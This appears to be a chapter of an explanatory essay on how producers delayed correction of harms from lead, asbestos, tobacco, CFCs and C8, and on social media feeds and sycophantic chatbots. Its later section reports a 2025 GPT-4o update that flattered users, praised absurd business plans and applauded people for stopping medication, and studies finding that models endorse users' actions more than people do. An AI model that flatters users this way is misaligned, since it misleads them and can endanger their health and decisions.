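| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1979 | 1973, in force from 1976 | 1996 | Before strong evidence, while they funded most of the research |
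| Lead paint | 1914 | 1943 | 1971 | 1978, new paint only | Between strong evidence and the first control |
| Asbestos | 1935 | 1955 | 1971 | 2024, new products only | After the first control |
| Cigarettes | 1939 | 1954 | 1965, in force from 1966 | Not reached | From 1954 onwards |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1988 | 1978 | 1996 | Between the aerosol ban of 1978 and DuPont's reversal in 1986 |
| C8 | 1970 inside DuPont, 1989 in public | 2012 | 2024 | Not reached | Before the public warning |

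Long delays also happen when no industry is involved, so a long delay does not prove that producers caused it. From 1943 to 1988, childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) pooled the studies available by 1970 and found that babies who slept on their fronts had about three times the odds of sudden death of babies who slept on their backs. The advice changed only in the early 1990s. Acting on the 1970 evidence might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK alone.

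No company profited from babies sleeping on their fronts, and new advice is much easier to introduce than a ban. Yet the correction took about 20 years, longer than the 11 years between strong evidence and the first control on cigarettes. The cases differ because the evidence on sleeping position was spread across separate studies that nobody had combined, whereas the US Surgeon General had endorsed the evidence on smoking by 1964. Neglect can explain a delay before people notice the evidence, but much less of the delay afterwards.

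### Countries with and without strong producers

If producers cause delay, countries where they are weak should act sooner. White lead seems to fit this pattern. France passed a ban in 1909. Britain was a leading producer before the First World War, and *The ILO and the Regulation of White Lead in Britain* (Heitmann, 2004) describes a four-year struggle there between supporters of a ban and supporters of regulation. Industrial interests won in 1926, and Britain regulated white lead instead of banning it.

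But France took a long time too. *Should the Use of White Lead as a Paint Be Forbidden*, an 1853 article, records that in 1837, 72 years before the law, the French Academy of Medicine welcomed a proposal to stop using white lead on public buildings. The proposed substitute, zinc white, was expensive and not very opaque, according to Robinson's *How a Norwegian chemist defeated lead paint*. Mass production of a better pigment, titanium white, began only in 1916. The defeat of the proposed British ban also harmed painters less than its supporters had feared. Heitmann reports that lead poisoning among painters fell markedly after 1926.

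The comparison is reversed for children. The United States was an important lead producer, but it banned lead in household paint in 1978, while French shops could sell lead paint until 1993, according to *Fighting Lead Poisoning*. *Plumbism reinvented* (Fassin and Naudé, 2004) dates the discovery of the French epidemic to 1985 and says that childhood lead poisoning took at least another five years to become an established public health problem there.

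The end of leaded petrol does not fit the pattern either. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, was American, but the United States began cutting lead in 1976 and finished in 1996. Much of Europe finished later. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) credits an international agreement with the phase-out there between 1998 and 2005. American carmakers needed unleaded petrol for their catalytic converters, which probably mattered more than where the additive's makers were based.

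Producers can also cause delay in countries where they have no factories. In 2010, the British company Innospec pleaded guilty to bribing Indonesian officials to keep buying the lead additive. A country without its own producers is therefore a poor example of what happens when producers don't interfere.

Asbestos bans fit the pattern best. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Chronology of Asbestos Bans and Restrictions* lists a Swedish ban on all asbestos products in 1986 and a Swiss ban on the main types, with some exceptions, in 1989. Brazil and Canada, which both mined asbestos, waited until about 2018, according to IISD's *Asbestos*. But a government with mining towns to protect may resist a ban even if no company lobbies it. Countries with bans have also recorded more deaths from mesothelioma, about 4.6 per million people a year compared with 1.8 elsewhere, and have better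 health systems to diagnose it, so the harm was more visible to their governments. Bans also tended to spread between neighbours in Europe, starting in the Nordic countries.

### Scores for industry influence

Two statistical studies compare many countries. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares tobacco industry interference in 30 countries, scored from 0 to 100, with how fully each country had adopted measures from a World Health Organization tobacco treaty, scored from 6 to 29.

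Each extra point on the interference score was associated with a tobacco control score 0.088 points lower. Brunei had the lowest interference score, 15, and the Dominican Republic the highest, 96. That 81-point gap corresponds to a difference of about seven points in tobacco control, nearly a third of the tobacco control scale. The result was similar in a larger set of 72 countries.

The index partly measures the government rather than the industry, so this is weaker evidence that interference works than it sounds. A quarter of the index's points depend on whether officials have protected themselves against lobbying, for example by disclosing their meetings with tobacco companies. When Lee and colleagues tested the seven parts of the index separately, only this part had a statistically significant link to tobacco control. A government that takes the treaty seriously will probably both protect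 itself and restrict smoking, even if the industry does nothing. *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dorotheo, 2015) also explains that tobacco control experts helped to design the scoring system, and these experts may be harsh on an industry they oppose.

Lee and colleagues found no significant link in countries where the state owns a tobacco company or a large share of one. There may have been too few such countries to detect one, or a state that earns money from cigarettes may have its own reason to act slowly.

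Allen, Wigley and Holmer (2022), in *Assessing the association between Corporate Financial Influence and implementation of policies*, compared policies on tobacco, alcohol and unhealthy food in 172 countries. They scored each country on how easily companies could influence politicians with money, using indicators such as whether it banned corporate donations. A country that scored ten points worse had adopted about 2.2 percentage points less of the recommended policies, after adjusting for wealth, democracy and other differences.

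On its own, the score accounted for 22.6% of the variation between countries. This figure can't be read as the companies' share of the delay, because it was calculated before the adjustment and describes differences between countries rather than years lost in any of them. The score also measures the opportunity to lobby rather than actual lobbying. Fragile states do worst on it, while the United States does well because it has well-developed rules on political money. Yet the United States had adopted fewer of the policies than Allen and colleagues' model predicted.

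### Lobbying against a climate bill

The best estimate of how lobbying affected a single bill concerns the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but the Senate never did. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 that lobbying had cut its chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%.

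They first had to identify which companies expected to lose. Public statements are unreliable, so they compared share prices with a prediction market, where people bet on whether the United States would pass such a law. The price of a bet shows how likely traders think the event is. Suppose the price implies that the bill's chances have risen from 40% to 50%, and a company's shares fall by 0.5% more than the rest of the market would explain. A change from no chance to certainty would be ten times as large, so investors apparently expect the law to cost that company about 5% of its value.

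Meng had already used this method in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* to estimate that the bill would reduce the value of listed companies by $150 billion. Meng and Rode then matched each company's expected gain or loss with what it had spent on lobbying over the bill. They used the results in a model of lobbying as a contest, in which each company spends money to raise or lower the bill's chances of passing.

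Companies that expected to lose from the bill, such as Marathon Oil and Ford, lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, such as General Electric, although the two sides spent similar amounts. Meng and Rode could not establish why, but they told Gabbatiss (2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*) that the expected losers might have been better at organising together, gathering information about the bill's effects or lobbying on related issues.

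An earlier estimate put the worldwide cost of the bill's failure at $467 billion. Lobbying lowered the bill's chance of success by 13 percentage points, so Meng and Rode put the expected climate damage from lobbying at about $60 billion, which is 13% of that cost.

Their estimate also gives a rough idea of how much delay lobbying can cause. The bill would have failed 45 times in 100 without lobbying and 58 times in 100 with it, so lobbying made the difference in about 13 of every 58 failures, or 22%. If Congress kept trying with the same odds, it would need an average of 1.8 attempts to pass the bill without lobbying and 2.4 with it, so the expected wait would be about 30% longer.

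The 13 points are the net effect of lobbying on both sides, so the opponents' lobbying alone must have reduced the bill's chance by more than that. Oil companies had been disputing climate science for years by 2009, and the 55% already reflects any votes they had won that way, so it isn't the bill's chance in a world without industry influence.

Other limitations could push the figure either way. Meng and Rode had data only for listed companies, which did about 86% of the spending, according to McMahon's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*. They also could not separate out the effects of every other event. In *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng lists President Obama's decision to put health care first, the rise of the Tea Party movement, and the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which cost the Democrats their filibuster-proof majority.

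### What secrecy can account for

Internal documents allow a different kind of estimate. If they show that a company knew about a harm years before anyone else, the gap is a rough upper limit on the delay its secrecy caused.

DuPont's internal note on C8 dates from 1970, 19 years before the public warning of 1989. For the 1978 monkey study, the gap is 22 years. Publishing the note in 1970 would probably have brought correction forward by less than 19 years, because the later steps would have taken longer than they did after 1989. Outside laboratories could hardly measure the chemical in 1970, and the United States had no general law on toxic substances until 1976.

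Cigarette makers kept less of the evidence secret on cancer than on addiction. Claude Teague's 1953 review for R. J. Reynolds drew on published research, so any careful reader of that research could have reached the same conclusion about cancer. But a Brown & Williamson lawyer wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive, 25 years before the Surgeon General reached that conclusion.

For CFCs, the gap is close to zero because scientists outside the industry made the discovery and governments paid for most of the research. It is also small for asbestosis, which the manufacturers' own trade journal discussed in 1930.

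These limits do not cover any delay from disputing public results, as 3M did with C8.

### Causes that overlap

The other causes of delay were real, but producers influenced most of them.

| Other cause | Where it mattered most | How producers added to it or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Asbestos | They could not change it, but they benefited from surveys of workers who had not yet fallen ill |
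| Poor measurement | Lead, C8 | They funded most lead research and withheld results on C8 |
| Lack of a good substitute | White lead before 1916, CFCs | DuPont stopped developing CFC substitutes around 1981 |
| Users' habits | Cigarettes | They denied that nicotine was addictive |
| State revenue and jobs | Cigarettes, asbestos | Asbestos producers had Canadian diplomats lobbying on their side |
| Burden of proof | Leaded petrol, asbestos | They argued for a stricter standard, and asbestos makers won one in court |

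Some resistance came from scientists with no financial stake. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames vested interests for opposing early action, but it also blames researchers who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

Because the causes interact, nobody can give each one a percentage and add them up. Suppose a ban requires both accepted evidence and a working substitute. Without interference, scientists would accept the evidence in year 10 and a substitute would be ready in year 20, so the ban would come in year 20. If a campaign delays acceptance by 15 years, to year 25, it delays the ban by only five years.

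Suppose the producer also stops work on the substitute, so that it isn't ready until year 25 either. Ending the campaign alone would no longer shorten the delay, because there would still be no substitute, and neither would restarting the research alone, because the evidence would still be in dispute. Judged separately, each tactic seems to have caused no delay, but together they caused five years of it. DuPont used both tactics together over CFCs around 1981.

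Governments can also contribute to delay. In 1956, doctors in Japan officially identified Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning. Waste from a factory owned by the chemical company Chisso caused it. According to the European Environment Agency, Chisso hindered research into the disease, and the government went along with this because it put industrial growth first. Chisso stopped using the polluting process in 1968. Either the government or the company could have stopped the pollution without the other's cooperation, so it makes little sense to divide responsibility for those 12 years between them.

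### False alarms and famous cases

All these cases involve products that turned out to be harmful, and in most of them companies fought correction for decades. Historians would have little to write about a firm that withdrew its product after the first warning, so the average producer has probably caused less delay than the ones in these cases. Leaving out products that turned out to be safe also makes early warnings look more reliable than they were.

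The European Environment Agency looked for false alarms, cases where precaution had gone wrong, for its first report on early warnings in 2001, but found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. For the 2013 report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of governments regulating a risk that wasn't real and accepted only four: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. Most of the others were real risks, unsettled questions, choices between two risks, or alarms that never led to regulation.

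The result is good evidence against the claim that regulators constantly ban harmless things. But four out of 88 doesn't measure how often warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner counted only mistaken regulations and excluded false warnings that officials rightly ignored. We would need to count those ignored warnings to know how often producers were right to ask for more evidence. One of the four mistakes, the swine flu programme, also caused some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks.

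### A range for each case

The ranges below are judgements about how much sooner the main American restrictions would have come if producers had sold the same products but had disclosed what they knew and had not fought the evidence or the rules. The cases with the strongest evidence against the producers come first.

| | Delay producers probably caused | The low figure assumes | The high figure assumes |
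|---|---|---|---|
| C8 | 10–20 years | Poor measurement and slow regulators would have used up much of the time gained | Earlier disclosure would have brought every later step forward |
| Leaded petrol | 10–25 years | Nobody would have acted before Patterson's measurements of 1965 | Independent research from 1926 would have found the harm by about 1950 |
| Lead paint | 5–20 years | Congress would have neglected the problem until the mid-1960s anyway | Congress would have acted when Baltimore did, in 1951 |
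| Cigarettes | 5–25 years | Habit and addiction would have blocked most strong rules | The public would have learned in 1963 that nicotine was addictive |
| Asbestos | 2–11 years | Producers caused only the White House delay of 1984–86 | Regulators would have adopted the workplace limit proposed in 1975, instead of waiting until 1986 for one as strict |
| CFCs | 0–5 years | Falling estimates of ozone loss would have stalled new rules anyway | DuPont would have kept working on substitutes between 1981 and 1986 |

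The ranges overlap too much to rank the cases precisely, but it is fairly clear that producers caused the largest share of the delay with C8 and the smallest with CFCs. DuPont's files show that the company kept its C8 results to itself, and none of the rival causes explains why. With CFCs, the science really did become less alarming for several years.

The cigarette range covers the delay in the stronger rules that came after 1965. Producers probably caused no more than a few years of the delay before the first warning label, because many doctors still distrusted statistical evidence in the 1950s. The asbestos range leaves out the 33 years between the 1991 court ruling and the 2024 ban, because the EPA and Congress share the blame for that delay.

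For lead and C8, even the high estimates of the delay producers caused are less than half of the time between the first warning and the first binding control. Producers account for a larger share of the delay after strong evidence existed. For lead paint, 28 years passed between strong evidence and the first federal control, and the estimated 5 to 20 years of delay from producers is about 20% to 70% of that time.

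### What a year of delay cost

Leaded petrol shows how much harm a single year's delay could do. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben's estimate of the damage from lead works out to roughly six IQ points for the average American born in the late 1960s, when about 3.5 million babies were born each year. If the phase-down had begun a year earlier, one fewer year's worth of children would have grown up at the peak of exposure. At six points per child, the loss for one year's births is about 21 million IQ points.

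Some of that lead came from paint and food. If petrol caused only half of the loss, each year of delay still meant about 10 million points lost, and ten years, the low figure for the delay on leaded petrol, meant about 100 million.

The same calculation would not work for paint. *The Conquest of Lead Poisoning* (Lanphear, 2007) reports that in the 1960s American hospitals admitted thousands of children a year with brain damage from lead, and that about a quarter of them died. But much of the paint that poisoned them was already on the walls, so a ban on new lead paint in 1960 would have saved few children that year. It would mainly have protected children who lived in homes painted after it, over the following decades.

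## Social media feeds and chatbots tuned to please users

Two widely used AI systems have already caused disputes like those over lead and cigarettes. The feeds on Facebook and Instagram show people the posts they are most likely to respond to, and OpenAI trained its chatbot ChatGPT partly on users' ratings of its answers. Both objectives helped earn money, but neither measured whether users were better off. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to major changes for teenagers only after years of lawsuits. OpenAI withdrew its most flattering version of ChatGPT within days, although some users later fought to keep a milder one.

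### Ranking by predicted engagement

Someone who opens Facebook has far more posts available than they will ever read. Software chooses among them in four steps:

1. It gathers candidate posts from friends, groups and strangers.
2. For each post, it predicts how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
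4. It shows the posts with the highest scores first and records what the user does, which improves the next predictions.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that a system Facebook introduced in 2018 gave 1 point to a like, 5 to an emoji reaction and 30 to a substantial comment.

| | Like | Emoji reaction | Substantial comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.45 |
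| Angry political post | 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.85 |

The political post ranks first, although the user is only a quarter as likely to like it. An angry comment adds as many points as a kind one.

Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) tested ranking of this kind on Twitter. They compared the posts the company's system chose for several hundred users with the latest posts from accounts those users followed. The system chose more angry posts and more attacks on political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the system picked.

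Facebook has sometimes revised the weights it uses to rank posts. According to the Washington Post, the company began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation. The company cut the weight of the angry face to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

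### What Meta's researchers found

Lawsuits have made some of Meta's internal research public. A New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, cited several documents in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026):

- In June 2019, staff studying inappropriate contact with children reported that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers.
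- In May 2020, a presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer visits and less time spent on the app.
- In October 2020, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules.
- In August 2022, researchers reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

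The figures on contact with predators are the most damaging, because they concern the company's own recommendations. Recommending children to predators is clearly dangerous, whatever causes teenage depression. The 18.3% figure is harder to interpret, because using Instagram too much may be a cause of a teenager's unhappiness or a result of it.

Another internal finding has the same problem. Meta's researchers found that "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The teenagers with body image problems may have looked for such posts themselves, but a system that ranks by engagement would then show them more.

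### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta and the survey company Nielsen ran an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to measure the effect of deactivating Facebook. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes it from filings by lawyers for American school districts, which are suing Meta and other platforms. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less.

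The filings allege that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that if Meta kept quiet, it would resemble the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cigarettes. The filings also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

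Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to Legal Reader, he described the study as a pilot meant to overcome *expectation effects* and said it had failed to do so. These effects are a real difficulty because people know whether they have quit Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do.

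But a failed pilot is a reason to design a better study, or at least to publish the result with a warning. The alleged statement to Congress is less clearly false, because Meta may have learned little about teenage girls from a one-week test of Facebook users. The documents were not public when the filings appeared, so outsiders could not check the quotations in context.

Any secrecy by Meta also hid less than DuPont's did over C8. In 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues published a trial in which about 2,700 Americans either quit Facebook for four weeks or kept using it. Those who quit became slightly happier. Meta's result would have added to this evidence, but other scientists already knew what to look for.

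### The dispute over teenage mental health

Meta and Google have argued in court that nobody has proved that social media causes mental illness. Cigarette makers once said much the same about lung cancer, but many researchers with no stake in Meta or Google have similar doubts about social media. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the whole population. The committee's report listed other proposed explanations for the decline in teenage mental health, including gun violence, poverty and isolation, as the New Mexico judgment notes.

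Surveys find only a weak overall link between adolescents' use of digital technology and their well-being. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The psychologist Jean Twenge, who testified in the New Mexico trial, has argued that such figures hide the problem because they combine social media with television and girls with boys. She finds a stronger link for girls who use social media heavily. As with Meta's 18.3% figure, causation could run in either direction.

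Facebook's early history gives better evidence of cause. The site opened to American colleges one group at a time from 2004. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that did not yet have it, and found that its arrival worsened mental health. However, these students were older than most of the teenagers in the lawsuits, and much of the rollout happened before Facebook had a news feed. The study therefore supports the idea that comparing oneself with others online does harm, but it doesn't show that ranking posts by engagement does.

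Larger deactivation trials have found small effects. Before the 2020 election, Allcott and other academics worked with Meta's researchers on trials of about 35,000 adult users. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on a measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The effect for Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations.

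Expectation effects probably make these figures too high, but other flaws could make them too low. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that a few weeks away may not undo harm that built up over years. A person who quits is also still surrounded by people who haven't, like a non-smoker in an office full of smokers.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the product in court by asking why people would keep using something that gave them a bad experience. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American university students how much money they would need to leave a platform for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if they were the only ones leaving. But they would have paid $28 for most students at their university, including themselves, to leave TikTok together,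 and $10 for the same on Instagram. Many stayed because everyone else was there, so continued use is poor evidence that a product makes people better off.

This research suggests that social media does teenagers a small amount of harm on average. Much greater harm to a minority is plausible but harder to prove. The research has found nothing like the tenfold difference in lung cancer deaths that Cornfield used against Fisher, so an honest scientist can still doubt that social media explains much of the rise in teenage depression.

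### Why researchers study users instead of design

Companies can influence this dispute without lying, because they control most of the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that they have steered research towards what users do and away from how platforms work. (Cailin O'Connor, one of the group, also helped to build the propaganda simulation described earlier.)

The tools that platforms gave academics mostly showed what people posted and shared. They showed little of what people saw, and gave researchers no way to test the ranking system directly. A scientist who needed to publish could therefore study users much more easily than platform design. Meta has since closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track popular posts, and X has ended affordable access to its data for academics.

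Google, Facebook and Twitter all paid for or assisted research on labels and "nudges" that discourage users from sharing falsehoods. Researchers at Facebook also argued that users' own choices did more than the algorithm to cause political polarisation. As with the tobacco industry's research on heredity, each study can be sound while the collection misleads, here by making users look like the main problem.

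Meta agreed to give four academic teams data on teenage users for a study of well-being, but the teams are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw. If the harm comes from particular posts, such as those about extreme dieting, these teams will probably miss it. Meta's own researchers had already found that kind of content was harmful.

Meta took 63 temporary measures against harmful content while academics were studying its platforms for the 2020 election project. The academics' papers did not at first mention these measures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution.

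They also accuse Meta of applying a more lenient statistical test to benefits than to harms. In the deactivation trial, which Nieman Lab calls the largest of its type, leaving Facebook seemed to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The researchers treated the result as not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes they had tested. Meta's researchers had made no such correction when they reported that the platform increased turnout. The correction was good practice, so the fault lies in not holding the turnout result to the same standard.

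Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from examples, and nobody has yet measured a funding effect for social media as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking. Some restrictions on data also protect users' privacy, a pressing concern since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused information from millions of Facebook accounts. The election project also published a result that was unwelcome for Meta, finding that people felt slightly better without its products.

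Other evidence points more directly to intent. *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (Matias and Epps, 2025) quotes a District of Columbia court ruling that Meta's leaders pressed internal researchers to "amend their research to limit Meta's potential liability". The school districts also allege that platforms tried to pay children's organisations to publicly defend the platforms' safety. According to the filings, TikTok staff boasted that the National PTA, a parent-teacher group the company sponsored, would "do whatever we want".

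### The verdicts of March 2026

Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Lawyers avoided it by suing over features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications.

In a Los Angeles trial, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and had developed depression and body dysmorphia. The companies blamed abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. On 25 March, the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. It awarded $3 million each in compensatory and punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The jurors had to decide only whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems, so they could find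 for her while accepting that she also had other troubles.

The judge refused a new trial in June. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). About 2,000 similar cases were pending at the time of the verdict.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. This case concerned what Meta told the public, including about child predators. The jury counted 75,000 violations, based on the number of under-18s who had used the platforms without proper information about the risks, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. The verdict therefore establishes deception but does not measure psychological harm.

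Biedscheid decided the rest of the case in August. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Meta to appeal $567M ruling in New Mexico child mental health case*, he found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. Meta said it would appeal. The two sums come to less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts at about $60 billion. The judge also ordered changes to the product, including a limit of 90 hours a month for minors, but PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that he set no deadline.

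### Meta's settlement with the states

Later that month, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from American states and territories without admitting wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta must pay $12 billion, hide teenagers' like counts by default and offer them a chronological feed. Shahid (2026) adds in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* that under-18s get a default limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta can keep infinite scroll. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance, but the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential.

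Meta will pay about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. Meta has a motive to do so, because a platform that gives up teenagers' late-night attention loses less if they cannot switch to a competitor. Similarly, DuPont wanted a treaty on CFCs partly because American rules alone would have helped its European rivals.

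Some opposition came from outside the industry. Techdirt's *Meta’s $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) objects that the agreement builds age checks into the platforms, which affects adults too.

The settlement came nine years after Twenge's widely read 2017 warning about smartphones and teenagers. As with leaded petrol and CFCs, binding controls arrived while scientists were still arguing about the size of the harm. That dispute makes it hard to say how much of the delay Meta caused. The delay is easier to attribute to Meta in the case of its recommendations of children to predatory adults, because its own staff had reported that problem by 2019.

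### The flattering update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, described it in 2022 and found in 2023 that people sometimes rated a well-written flattering answer above a correct one. Training on human ratings could therefore teach a model to flatter.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In an update to the GPT-4o model, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company later said that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

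Suppose a user shares a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up score has a weight of 0.2, the honest reply has the higher total, 0.86 to 0.78. If the weight is 0.5, the flattering reply does, 1.05 to 0.95. Designers can therefore produce a flattering chatbot without wanting one, by giving slightly too much weight to a signal that seems sensible.

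OpenAI released the new version after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the evaluation and trial results. The trial users could not have caught the problem, because the sycophancy helped win their approval.

OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025. Users soon shared screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and applauding people for stopping their medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

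OpenAI corrected the problem so quickly partly because the harm appeared immediately. Anyone could see the fault in a screenshot and reproduce it at home, whereas an asbestos worker might wait 30 years for a diagnosis. OpenAI also had a perfect substitute in the version it had been running a few days earlier. The embarrassment probably threatened its business more than the flattery helped it.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

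Restoring the old version did not end milder sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A company that relied on ratings or return visits would therefore have seen no sign of a problem.

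On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, while others missed its warmth and said losing it was like losing a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

The users' attachment was sincere, so OpenAI did not need to manufacture this resistance, and GPT-4o may have been a real comfort to some of them. But OpenAI gained from giving in, because it was satisfying paying customers. Smokers and cigarette makers had a similar common interest, although OpenAI, unlike the cigarette makers, had been trying to withdraw its product.

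OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which was probably hundreds of thousands of people. The obvious fault had lasted about three days, but the model stayed in use for six months after OpenAI first tried to replace it.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to a press release quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If those warnings existed, the delay in correcting the milder sycophancy that preceded the April 2025 update began when OpenAI released the model in May 2024.

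State governments followed in June 2026, when Florida sued OpenAI and a group of 42 attorneys general demanded records on how it keeps users engaged and how it handles sycophancy, as eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports. On 14 October, eight more states filed suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. These eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to a single argument than to independent judgements.

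*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is deception. The states say that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. As in the cases against Meta, the states describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways to manipulate users and keep them coming back.

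OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that when the 42 states began their investigation in June, OpenAI said it took their concerns seriously and would engage constructively.

Manipulation is harder to prove than deception. The April update shows that a badly weighted reward can produce flattery by accident, and OpenAI withdrew the update rather than profit from it. Internal messages showing that managers valued sycophancy because it increased use would be much stronger evidence of manipulation. Proving deception requires showing only that what the company said about safety differed from what it knew.

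### OpenAI's grants for mental health research

In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. A week earlier, its lawyers had argued that it was not to blame for the suicide of a Californian teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. Matias and Epps call the programme "grantwashing", meaning that a company gets credit for supporting research but gives scientists too little money and information to find anything out.

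OpenAI's grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000 each. The median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918, so OpenAI's whole fund would have paid for about three such projects. Matias and Epps compare the fund with Meta's 2019 grants of $50,000 each to six scientists studying Instagram and well-being. They want AI companies to give 3–5% of their research budgets to independent safety research instead.

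Matias and Epps go too far in saying that small studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results, because a cheap pilot can show whether a larger study is worth running. But small studies are more likely to miss a real harm, and the simulations of selective sharing showed how useful a supply of weak results can be to a company that wants to create doubt. Matias and Epps have no evidence that OpenAI intends to use the grants this way, and they say the harm does not depend on its intentions.

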